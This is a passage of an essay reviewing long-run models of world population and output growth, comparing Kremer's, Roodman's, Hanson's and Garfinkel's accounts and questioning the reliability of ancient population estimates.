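They fitted the constants to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the mid-twentieth century. The best fit had a *k* of 0.99 and a *K* of 179 billion, and the estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. Because *k* is almost 1, the formula is close to 179 billion divided by the number of years left until the end date. A century before that date, it gives about 1.9 billion people. The fitted end date was 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way.

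Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* He and his colleagues wanted governments to think about controlling population, and calculated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half to keep the population constant.

The forecast did well for three decades. World population was above the curve in 1960, and its growth rate peaked later that decade at about 2.1% a year. By the mid-1970s the growth rate had fallen below what the curve required, but population was far enough above the curve to stay there until about 1993. By 2019 world population was 7.6 billion, compared with more than 23 billion on the curve. Moving the end date 5.5 years later, to the edge of the stated margin, still gives about 14 billion.

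The date has now passed, and UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) notes that global fertility is slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended roughly that cut, but it happened without the deliberate worldwide population control they had in mind.

### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) proposed a more specific reason for the acceleration by combining two older ideas. One is that a larger population contains more inventors, and everybody can use an invention once somebody has made it. The other comes from Thomas Malthus, who thought that people multiply until they are close to subsistence again. Malthus's theory implies that before industry, better technology raised incomes only temporarily and eventually led to a larger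 population that was not much richer, as Ashraf and Galor (2011) describe in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*. Together, the two ideas form a loop in which more people make more inventions, better inventions produce more food, and more food supports more people.

In its simplest form the model needs only a few equations. Output, *Y*, depends on technology, *A*, and population, *p*, with the amount of land fixed:

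Y = A × p^α

The constant α lies between 0 and 1, so adding workers to the same land raises output less than proportionally. Population adjusts until output per person equals a subsistence level, *ȳ*. That gives:

p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1 − α))

Each person is equally likely to invent something, so technology grows at a rate of *g* × *p*, where *g* is a constant. Because population follows technology, it must grow too:

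growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate, so *B* is 1. The engineers in Illinois had found almost exactly that value without using economics. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years by comparing the growth rate between successive dates with the population at the earlier date. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that one version of this test, using data up to 1960, estimated *B* at 1.22, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.11. Another version gave 1.03. Both estimates are close to what the model predicts.

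In *Doomsday Revisited*, the physicist Brandon Carter (2022) describes the same regularity by counting lives. He writes that roughly the same number of people, on the order of ten billion, took part in each doubling of the world's population since our species emerged. If each person contributes equally to progress, a world of 4 million people needs a hundred times as long as a world of 400 million to make the same proportional gain.

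An obvious weakness of this evidence is that many other things rose along with population and its growth rate, including trade, farming and the stock of inherited knowledge. In a single worldwide series, any of them would appear to speed up growth.

Kremer's second test partly avoids this problem by comparing places. When the last Ice Age ended, rising seas covered the land bridges that had joined the Americas, Australia and Tasmania to other land. For about ten thousand years, the people there had little or no contact with the large connected population of Africa, Asia and Europe. If more people produce more ideas, the most populous region should have had the most advanced technology by the time European ships arrived, from about 1500 onward, and it did. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and in some places writing. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and the few thousand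 people of Tasmania had a simpler set of tools. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes Kremer's conclusion that such facts "are difficult to reconcile" with models in which population has no effect on technology.

The ranking fits the theory well, but it is based on only a few cases. The regions with the most people were also the largest, so they had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Either the larger population or the wider choice of species could have produced the same ranking. Small groups may also fall behind because they lose skills through copying errors, as in Henrich's model, even if each person is just as inventive as people in larger groups.

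An equation based on world population counts everyone in the same pool of inventors, but a farmer in Mexico could not use an idea from China in AD 1000. Before 1500, it would make more sense to fit a separate curve to each isolated region. Roodman considered doing this but found the records for the Americas too short and uncertain. Eurasia dominates the world total at every date, so leaving out the other regions changes little, and the worldwide curve is mainly evidence about Eurasia.

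### Estimating output for twelve thousand years

Population became a poor measure of technology once the demographic transition began, because richer societies started having fewer children. David Roodman, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, therefore studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He considers output a better indicator of the capacity to innovate, as he explains in a plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He wrote the paper itself in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026.

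Nobody recorded world output until recently, so researchers multiply estimates of population by estimates of income per person. The economic historian Angus Maddison produced the standard income figures, which start at AD 1 and have large gaps before 1820. DeLong (1998) was the first to estimate output over a million years. He noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew about one percentage point a year faster for every extra $1,165 of income per person. He used that relationship to infer ancient incomes from population growth rates. He also added a fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods that ordinary statistics miss.

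Roodman rejected both steps. The relationship between income and population growth comes from a period when people were escaping Malthusian limits, and it may not have held when those limits applied. It also implied that income rose between AD 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison later estimated a slight fall. The quality and variety of goods increased before 1800 too, but nobody knows by how much.

For his own series, he used Maddison's figures where they exist and assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year (in 1990 dollars) in 10,000 BC. He filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. The table shows selected dates, with doubling times calculated from average growth since the date in the row above.

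| Date | People (millions) | Income per person (1990 dollars) | Gross world product (billions of 1990 dollars) | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | – |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 404 | 2.0 | 14,900 years |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 444 | 22 | 1,160 years |
| AD 1 | 168 | 467 | 78 | 550 years |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | 1,630 years |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | 420 years |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 220 years |
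| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 | 49 years |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 39 years |
| 2000 | 6,077 | 6,057 | 36,806 | 18 years |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | 19 years |

The doubling time falls from about fifteen thousand years to less than twenty, with one long reversal in the first millennium AD. Output and population are not independent evidence for this acceleration. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, population grew about 110-fold while income per person rose by just over half, so nearly all the growth in output came from population growth. Roodman's way of filling the gaps makes the two series even more alike. He points out that average income in Europe probably rose after the Black Death, because fewer people shared the land, but in his series world income falls along with population.

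### A curve with accidents

Earlier researchers mostly drew a smooth curve and treated the distance between it and the data as error. Historical accidents have lasting effects, however. A plague that halves output also slows later growth, if growth depends on size, and an early invention does the reverse. Roodman built such accidents into the equation itself:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

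The first term is the hyperbolic growth already described. The constant δ stands for a steady loss or gain that does not depend on size, such as forgetting. The last term adds a random shock, *dW*, at every moment, and σ sets how large the shocks are. Roodman chose how the shocks depend on output to keep the equation solvable, and he warns that the model may therefore overstate or understate how random history was.

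His preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles. Under exponential growth *B* would be zero, which is eleven standard errors below his estimate.

He then used the fitted equation to simulate alternative histories that all begin with the output of 10,000 BC. Output explodes before 3000 BC in one simulation and has still not exploded by AD 5000 in others. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Some agreement is to be expected, because he had fitted the equation to the same history, but the result does show that an equation with four constants can produce something that closely resembles the record.

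*B* should be above zero if an economy can invest its output in better technology as well as in more workers and machines. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. In one generation, the economy doubles all four inputs. Twice as many workers, machines and educated people produce twice as much, and twice as much technology doubles that again, so output rises to four. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from two units to six and output to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

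Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate, however much people invest in it. Roodman shows that if every input both affects output and depends on it, steady growth almost never occurs. He therefore considers the acceleration over thousands of years easier to explain than the steady growth of US income per person, which has averaged 1.7% a year since 1820.

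### Infinite output in 2047

In simulations that start from output in 2019, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of about sixteen years either way. Under the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes that the equation is right and will stay right, so it is no guide to the real odds.

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He discusses several factors missing from the equation that would matter more as growth sped up. Innovations take time to spread, so growth comes in finite steps and, as in Ord's analysis, never reaches infinity. People would also change how much they save and invest if the economy doubled every year. Energy and natural resources are also limited. In his simulation with several inputs, where production could use up resources, output took off and then collapsed to zero.

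He takes the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could one day grow far faster or collapse. In his plain-language account, he adds that if the long-term pattern continues, another economic explosion will follow, and that AI is its most plausible cause. The equation doesn't include AI, so naming it as the cause is his own judgement.

The year 2047 is also much less certain than its margin suggests. Using annual instead of ten-yearly data after 1950 moves the median to 2073. Adding the period before 10,000 BCE gives 2041 or 2060, depending again on how many recent observations Roodman includes. When he stopped his series in 2000, the median was 2031, so nineteen more years of data made it sixteen years later. DeLong's series, also stopped in 2000, gave 2022.

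The predicted date of the singularity recedes because output is growing more slowly than the fitted curve implies. At the level of output in 2019, the fitted constants imply growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth was about 3%. On a smooth hyperbola with this *B*, the singularity is about 25 years away when growth is 7% and about 60 years away when growth is 3%. If growth stays at 3%, the same calculation in 2040 will still put the singularity about 60 years away.

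### Ripples or breaks?

Roodman plotted output against the number of years left before 2047, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the points fell close to a straight line from 10,000 BC to the present. He writes that the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle ripples on a long-term climb". If those revolutions are only ripples on one curve, writing and printing can hardly be where the explosion began.

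The population figures behind the series show no jump when writing or printing was invented. World population doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, mostly before writing existed, and doubled again over about the next thousand years. It grew by 25% in the fifteenth century, partly because it was recovering from the Black Death. It then grew by 27% in the sixteenth century, when presses were spreading through Europe, and by 8% in the seventeenth. However, only a few cities had writing in 3000 BC, and only a small part of the world had European-style presses in 1600, so even a large local effect would barely show in the world totals.

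A straight line on such a graph can also hide large changes. The vertical axis runs from about $1 billion to $100 trillion, so a doubling of output takes up only 6% of its height. A century of output at twice the level of the curve would look like a small bump.

Roodman therefore tested the nineteenth century separately. He fitted the equation only to data up to 1700 and simulated what might follow. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He then added the 1820 figure and tested 1870, and added the 1870 figure and tested 1913. Both results were above the 90th percentile, even though the equation was now fitted to the earlier growth too. If the equation were right, the chance of three such results in a row anywhere among his 14 test dates would be about 1%. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Output since 1990 has been low by the same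 test, part of a slowdown that began around 1960.

The equation also fails when he applies it to income per person, which stayed nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose steeply. No single hyperbola of this kind matches both periods, and in the median simulation income per person explodes before 6600 BC. The equation fits population alone about as well as it fits output, but with a median explosion date of 2175. Total output looks like one curve partly because income per person began to grow rapidly just as population growth was about to slow. Before 1500, almost all growth in output came from population growth, whereas between 1820 and 2019 population grew sevenfold and income per person nearly fourteenfold. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has criticised the hyperbolic account, both think a few separate steps may describe the record better.

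The one-curve view leaves room for at most one of the candidate starting points, language, which came long before the data begin. Roodman prefers to start his series in 10,000 BC partly because he thinks people could share ideas much more flexibly once they had language, which he places 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. When he included estimates back to a million years ago, the equation implied a 98% chance that humanity would never take off. The process may have changed between then and 10,000 BC, our ancestors may have been lucky, or the oldest population figures, which are little more than guesses, may be wrong.

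### What output can show about intelligence

For the period before the Industrial Revolution, total population is a better guide to useful knowledge than the standard of living. Jones (1999) notes in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* that average living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years, although technology improved and population grew a great deal. Judging by incomes alone, people would seem to have learned almost nothing.

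Population growth, however, exaggerates the gain in technology. In Kremer's model with an α of two-thirds, population rises with the cube of technology, so the 110-fold increase between 10,000 BC and 1500 would require technology to become only about five times as productive. Output also leaves out knowledge that doesn't increase production, such as most of astronomy, and it can rise for reasons largely unrelated to knowledge, such as a better climate or newly cleared land.

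The larger difficulty is that growth can accelerate in these models without anyone getting better at thinking. In Kremer's equations, each person improves technology at the same constant rate, *g*, so a hunter in 10,000 BC contributes as much as an engineer in 1900, and progress speeds up only because there are more people. Such growth would still pass the acceleration test. It is an intelligence explosion if a larger population counts as more intelligence, as it might for Evans and colleagues, who treat groups as units of thought, but not if the explosion requires better methods of thinking.

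An invention such as writing or printing might instead raise *g*, or the constant *s* in Roodman's equation, by helping each person learn and discover more. The close fit of a single curve is evidence against very large jumps of this kind. If printing had doubled *s* in 1450 and nothing else had changed, the time left before output became infinite would have fallen from about 600 years to 300, moving that date to around 1750.

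A smaller effect could easily have escaped notice. If printing had permanently raised *s* by 10%, the explosion would have come more than fifty years sooner on a smooth curve, but output would have been only about 2.5% higher after a century. The database from which Roodman took his margins of error lists a 25% margin for population in 1700.

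## Or did growth change in a few separate steps?

Roodman treats everything since 10,000 BC as one process disturbed by chance events. The economist Robin Hanson divides the same history into a few long periods, which he calls growth modes, and thinks the economy grew at a roughly constant rate in each. If he is right, growth sped up only when a new mode took over, so an explosion could have started at only a few dates.

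### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models world output as a combination of parts that each grow exponentially. Suppose an economy has an old part of 1,000 units that doubles every 900 years, and a new part of one unit that doubles every 15 years. At first the economy grows by only 0.08% a year, because the new part is small. It grows by 0.2% a year after 75 years, 2.3% after 150 years and 4.6% after 225 years. Total growth accelerates for more than two centuries, even though each part grows at a constant rate.

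Hanson used DeLong's estimates of world output but replaced the population figures from before 10,000 BC with two newer ones. A sum of four exponentials missed the data by 1.8% on average, while the best-fitting hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. One of the four exponentials, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious period of history and seemed only to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough.

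He therefore tried a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here *x* and *y* are the contributions of the old and new modes. If *a* is 1, the formula is a simple sum. A large *a* makes the switch abrupt, and an *a* close to zero makes it very slow. Hanson needed only three modes with this formula, and the average error was 1.7%. The estimated *a* was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which he explains by competition between the two for land and labour. It was only 0.094 for the change to industry, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farms with better technology.

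The table shows the results from the version of May 2000. Its first row, on animal brains, is there for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Doublings during the mode | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | About 16 (brain size) | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 (world output) | 150 times |
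| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 (world output) | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 (world output) | 140 times |

The comparison with the hyperbola favours Hanson's model more than it should. His model has eight adjustable numbers (a starting size and a growth rate for each mode, and a value of *a* for each transition), while a hyperbola has three, and extra adjustable numbers almost always improve a fit. Hanson also used a smooth hyperbola, whereas Roodman's later version allows for plagues and other accidents.

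### A next mode that doubles in weeks

Each mode in the table grew roughly 140 to 250 times faster than the one before. If a fourth mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy's doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson admits it is hard to see how an economy could grow that fast, but points out that earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand.

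This narrow range comes from only three ratios, and one of them compares the growth of brains with the growth of output, which Hanson says are not directly comparable. If brains had doubled every fifteen million years, as in the Moravec estimate that Tyler quotes, output under hunting would have grown only 67 times faster than brains. Dividing industry's doubling time by 67 gives a next doubling time of about five weeks.

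The 6.3-year doubling time is also doubtful, because the world economy has never grown that fast. It is the model's estimate of the rate at which industrial growth will settle once the transition is complete. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson still expected the economy to approach a doubling time of about six years. But in Roodman's series, output doubled only every 19 years between 2000 and 2019, no faster than in the late twentieth century. If 19 years is the true industrial doubling time, the industrial economy grows only about 48 times faster than the farming economy did, and the three ratios give next doubling times of about four weeks, six and a half weeks and five months.

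Hanson's own forecasts of the doubling time have varied even more. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave a range of one month to four years. The simple sum of four exponentials gives a range of about 18 days to four years, and by December 2000 Hanson was suggesting a doubling time of days.

The date is even less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode model, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold.

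In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky calls Hanson's forecast a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern. Two transitions between modes show that growth can speed up a great deal, but they are too few to show how large the next change would be, or whether there will be one.

### Did industry bring a new way of spreading knowledge?

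In Hanson's model, a new growth mode exists on a small scale long before it affects the whole economy, so something in the eighteenth century should already have been growing at the later industrial rate. Hanson looked for it in figures on science collected by the historian Derek de Solla Price. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. The number of important discoveries had doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10.

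Hanson suggests, "though only weakly", that the industrial mode was a new way of spreading knowledge. Seeds and tools had spread mainly from neighbour to neighbour, while scientific ideas spread in print between specialists in the same subject, who did not need to live near one another. If this is right, the Industrial Revolution was partly a change in how people learned from each other, and there is a stronger case for calling it an intelligence explosion than if it had depended only on coal and machines. But a similar doubling time doesn't show that journals caused the growth, and several other things may have grown at rates within such a wide range.

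Neither writing nor printing is a separate mode. Both arrived during the farming period, which has a single growth rate in the model. Hanson thinks most large changes either mattered little for growth or would have happened in a similar form at about the same time anyway. In the second case, writing could still have been important, since farming economies may have kept doubling every 900 years only because people kept making inventions like it. But writing would then have helped maintain the growth rate without raising it, so it fails the acceleration test.

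Printing could also have helped to start the industrial mode. Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only when an economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, and printing was a technology that scientific journals needed. Between 1650 and 1750, journals and scientific societies doubled about every 30 years. Western Europe's output of books had grown at about that rate between the fourteenth century and 1550. The match may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that a fast-growing system for sharing knowledge existed long before its effects were visible in total economic output.

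The model could also have missed a modest effect. Hanson judged partly by eye how many modes the data needed, and his largest errors came from ups and downs lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years. If writing had raised growth for a thousand years, the model would probably have treated it as one of these fluctuations.

### Garfinkel's case against a smooth curve

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) asks whether growth was accelerating before the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He compares two explanations. In one, growth has followed the same rule since farming began, and its rate has risen with the size of the population. In the other, which he calls a phase transition, a barrier fell or a new feedback began within a few centuries, and growth went from slow to fast.

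Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to population figures, starting in 10,000 BC and adding one date at a time. Until about 1750, the estimate of *B* was not significantly above zero, so he could not rule out exponential growth. The estimate was also significantly below 1, the value in Kremer's model. When he gave longer intervals more weight, *B* was above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of one data point, the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Without that point, there was no sign of acceleration until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

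Including the modern figures doesn't settle the question. Garfinkel gives the example of a population that does not grow before 1700 and then grows by 2% a year. The same test would find a *B* above zero, so a hyperbola can seem to fit a record in which the growth rate changes only once.

Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence that does not depend on the usual population estimates. Archaeologists date charcoal and human remains by measuring radioactive carbon, and they use the number of finds from each period as a rough guide to population size. They have to correct for older remains being more likely to have disappeared. Most of the regional graphs he found show a short, steep rise, which the researchers often link to the beginning of intensive farming. In many regions, population then stayed level or fell. Averaged over the few thousand years around each rise, growth was about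 as fast as the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500.

If early farmers in some regions multiplied as fast as people did in the Middle Ages, growth did not accelerate steadily between the two periods. But Garfinkel read these results from published graphs and did no statistical analysis. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon counts are useless for choosing between the two explanations.

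His other reasons for leaning towards a phase transition come from history. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions of the Industrial Revolution, although China had about thirty times as many people and was similarly advanced. That is hard to explain if population drives invention. Much of China's growth between AD 200 and 1800 seems to have come from new crops, newly cleared land and larger markets, and less of it from better machines. In modern times, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for long periods, so institutions can hold growth back whatever the population. Perhaps similar barriers once held back every country.

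Garfinkel thinks the most likely alternative to a hyperbola is that growth in each earlier era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its rate, rather than steady as in Hanson's modes.

### Replies from Roodman and Christiano

Roodman replied under Garfinkel's post that much of it tested whether *B* equals 1, when what matters is whether *B* is above zero. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. His own estimate of *B* for population up to 1700 lay between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean steady exponential growth, and also values almost as high as the 0.55 that Roodman found for output. Garfinkel's test is therefore evidence against Kremer's value of *B*, but it provides little evidence about smaller values.

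Roodman also objected to saying that a curve fits "well" without specifying how the errors should behave. Otherwise, someone could draw the Manhattan skyline through the population data and call every gap an error. To test a curve, a researcher has to say in advance what random errors would look like, usually that each is independent of the others. If a curve levels off in 1950 while population keeps rising, every later error has the same sign, which shows the curve is wrong. Garfinkel agreed he had never said what would count as confirmation. He then proposed as a standard that, with accurate data from 5000 BC to 1700, the estimate of *B* should not be significantly below 0.5.

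Roodman still finds separate steps plausible, and the radiocarbon evidence was his favourite part of the post. His own equation had failed to predict nineteenth-century growth. But he knows of no simple theory that produces such steps. Taken literally, Hanson's formula implies that the beginnings of farming and industry already existed two million years ago and have grown at fixed rates ever since.

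The AI researcher Paul Christiano also defends continuous acceleration in the discussion of Garfinkel's post. He thinks any particular version of a model with three separate growth rates deserves less confidence before anyone looks at the data, because the model has more adjustable numbers. He adds that in the best data, from after 1500, growth speeds up over several centuries, which three exponentials fit badly. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce much the same data. Part of the rise after 1500 may also be a one-off effect of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which let farmers in Europe and Asia feed more people.

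Christiano accepts Garfinkel's main point about the quality of the older data. In the figures Roodman uses, population doubled about every 1,900 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,100 years from then until 1500. If 238 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 168 million, the doubling time would be about 1,700 years in both periods, and there would be no acceleration. That would be an error of about 40%, which is within the 75% margin of error for AD 1 in the database Roodman used for his margins.

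Christiano concludes that without these figures people should mostly return to their earlier views, which for him means continuous but irregular acceleration. In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes suggested that continuous acceleration and separate steps may differ mainly in scale. The gains from any one invention level off once everyone who can use it has it. Total growth looks smooth when many such gains come close together, but the economy seems to stagnate between steps when they are far apart.

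The disagreement matters less for forecasts than for deciding when the explosion began. Garfinkel says if growth has jumped twice, a simple estimate would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. Roodman points out that a series of ever-faster growth modes, each shorter than the last, would also lead to a singularity.

### How researchers made the ancient figures

Nearly everyone in this debate uses the same population estimates. Most come from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Kremer used it for dates from 10,000 BC onward, DeLong used Kremer's figures, and Hanson used DeLong's. Maddison relied on the atlas for many countries before 1500, and Roodman used both the atlas and Maddison. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman notes that researchers often copied or adjusted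 one another's numbers, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them.

Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls many of the estimates in McEvedy and Jones's atlas little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that there are almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages. For Burma, they had one count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871, yet they estimated its population back to 400 BC.

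Guinnane inferred from the numbers how they probably filled the gaps. They often started from an early census and worked backwards using round figures. Austria, for example, gains exactly 250,000 people in every half-century from 1650 to 1800. They gave similar places identical growth rates, so 35% of countries have the same growth between AD 1 and 1000. They also guessed how many people an economy could support and used that guess as its population. A researcher who uses these population figures to measure the economy is partly recovering their assumptions about it.

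The most serious problem for this debate is that McEvedy and Jones had a growth curve in mind when they made their population estimates. They defended their world total for AD 1 partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted. According to Guinnane, they wanted their estimates to show a constant growth rate until the late Middle Ages. Hanson assumes a constant rate in his farming mode, and a constant rate in the data would also make Garfinkel's test less likely to find acceleration before 1700. Garfinkel says that his result carries little weight because the data are so poor.

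The figures for hunters are also unreliable. One of the two estimates that Hanson substituted was half a million people around 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss's original calculation and found that its own assumptions give 9.65 million. Weiss agreed that there was probably a mistake. The corrected number would mean more people in 750,000 BC than in 10,000 BC, and so no growth during most of the hunting mode. Hanson's other estimate, about 10,000 people two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, who may have been only a small part of the population.

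Historians also disagree about much later dates. *Flipping the Narrative in 'Slouching Towards Utopia'* (2025) quotes the historian Sean Manning, who sees little value in estimating world population in 6000 BC when estimates for the Americas in 1492 still differ by a factor of five. He prefers local records. Those from Babylonia and medieval England show population and wages moving in cycles, with wages usually falling as population rose.

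Roodman tested whether errors in the old figures would change his results. He multiplied or divided output by about 2.7 in 10,000 BC and by smaller amounts at later dates. *B* stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median explosion date moved by only a few years. Output has grown about 46,000-fold since 10,000 BC, so even an error of this size changes the overall pattern very little. But he assumed that the errors shrink smoothly over time, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the atlas's figures leave out real bursts and declines.

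### What remains without the figures before 1500

We need very little ancient data to show that population grew much faster in recent centuries than it did on average before 1500. Estimates of 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 438 million in 1500 imply an average doubling time of about 1,700 years, whatever happened in between. If the first estimate is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the average is still between about 1,100 and 3,300 years. Population doubled about every 260 years from 1500 to 1820, and about every 40 years between 1950 and 2000.

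The evidence also still supports a speed-up between 1500 and the mid-twentieth century, although Garfinkel warns that most countries' figures for much of that period are still guesses. Growth has not kept accelerating since. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* reports that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

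Without reliable figures, nobody can tell whether growth before 1500 was steady, gradually accelerating or a series of bursts and declines. The data therefore can't support either Hanson's forecast of a doubling time of weeks, which relies on growth rates for hunting and farming, or the claim that growth followed one smooth curve from the first farms to the factories.

World population totals therefore cannot show whether writing sped up growth. A flat stretch in the figures after 3300 BC may only reflect what McEvedy and Jones assumed, so it is not good evidence that writing had no effect either. Comparisons between places are more useful because they don't depend on knowing the world's population. Kremer needed only a rough idea of which isolated regions had the most people to rank them, and Dittmar's evidence on printing comes from comparing individual cities.

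## Was the Industrial Revolution the explosion, and has it ended?

World output has grown much faster since about 1800 than in any earlier period. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi places the singularity in "the long nineteenth century", says that it ended by the close of 1918, and thinks science fiction writers are wrong to keep putting it in the future. His later article with Farrell dates its start to the Industrial Revolution.

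### Shalizi's checklist

In a short post that he calls a "semi-crank pet notion", Shalizi lists what people expect of a future singularity and finds all of it in the nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially, but so unpredictably that even geniuses could not make long-term forecasts. Human life changed in profound and disorienting ways. Old limits of space and time disappeared, and people embraced machines. Vast, inhuman systems came to process information and control what people did, and they drew in more and more of the world.

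Shalizi says these systems were markets and modern bureaucracies, both public and private. A large railway company, for example, depended on timetables, accounts and reports from thousands of employees, and no one person knew everything needed to run it. Shalizi does not think such systems are intelligent in the way people are, although they calculate all the time.

The economist Brad DeLong agrees that the singularity is in the past but gives it a longer history. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, DeLong (2013) writes that economies before 1800 changed so slowly that a historian would need to look at about 500 years to see the change. From about 1750, economic change drove the rest of history. He thinks the years from 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities, and the years from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns that the rest of the world is likely to follow. In 2013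 only 10% of people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year, so he considered the transformation half finished.

Most of Shalizi's list concerns how much life changed, which is closer to Chalmers's loose sense of "singularity" than to an intelligence explosion. No item on the list requires a feedback loop or a rising growth rate. An empire, for example, can also draw in more and more of the world without either.

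The Industrial Revolution passes the existence test because engineers used machine tools to make better machine tools. But people did the thinking in every office and market, even if nobody directed the whole system, so it fails the autonomy test.

The Industrial Revolution does better on the acceleration test than any earlier candidate. In Roodman's figures, world output doubled about every 220 years before 1820, every 49 years between 1820 and 1913, and every 18 years in the second half of the twentieth century. The speed-up therefore did not end in 1918, Shalizi's end date. That date fits the richest countries better, because their incomes have grown at a fairly steady rate since about 1900.

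The test also requires that feedback caused the acceleration. That is easier to judge if we know when growth began and what else was changing at the time. England has some of the best records for this.

### When did English productivity start to grow?

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870, where productivity means how much an economy produces from given amounts of land, labour and capital. Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity. Plagues, including the Black Death of 1348, halved England's population between 1300 and 1450. The survivors had more land each, so their wages rose even though they had not learned to produce more from the same resources.

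Bouscasse and his co-authors therefore worked out how much wages would rise from a fall in population alone. Their simplest model is:

real wage = (1 − α) × A × (land / workers)^α

*A* is productivity, the amount of land is fixed, and α measures how strongly wages respond to the number of workers. The Black Death suddenly cut the number of workers, for reasons unrelated to productivity. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.70. The comparison leaves out the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages down.

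With this value, wages rise by about 62% when the number of workers halves. If they rise by more than that, productivity must have grown too. By the 1630s, England's population and wages were almost exactly where they had been around 1300. If productivity had grown, the same number of people would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, wages began to rise above the level that the old relationship implied for a given population.

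The full model adds capital and the effect of wages on population growth. It also allows land to become less important to production after 1760. The table compares its estimates with those of the simple model.

| Period | Productivity growth per decade, simple model | Productivity growth per decade, full model | Doubling time, full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1250 to 1600 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 1600 to about 1800 | 4% | 2% | About 350 years |
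| 1810 to 1860 | 19% | 5% | About 140 years |

The starting date is less certain than the table suggests. The models allow one change in the growth rate between 1550 and 1800, and 1600 is the most likely decade. But the simple model gives only a 59% chance that growth began before 1640, and a 73% chance that it began before 1680. The models assume a second change in 1810, so the results can't show when the Industrial Revolution began.

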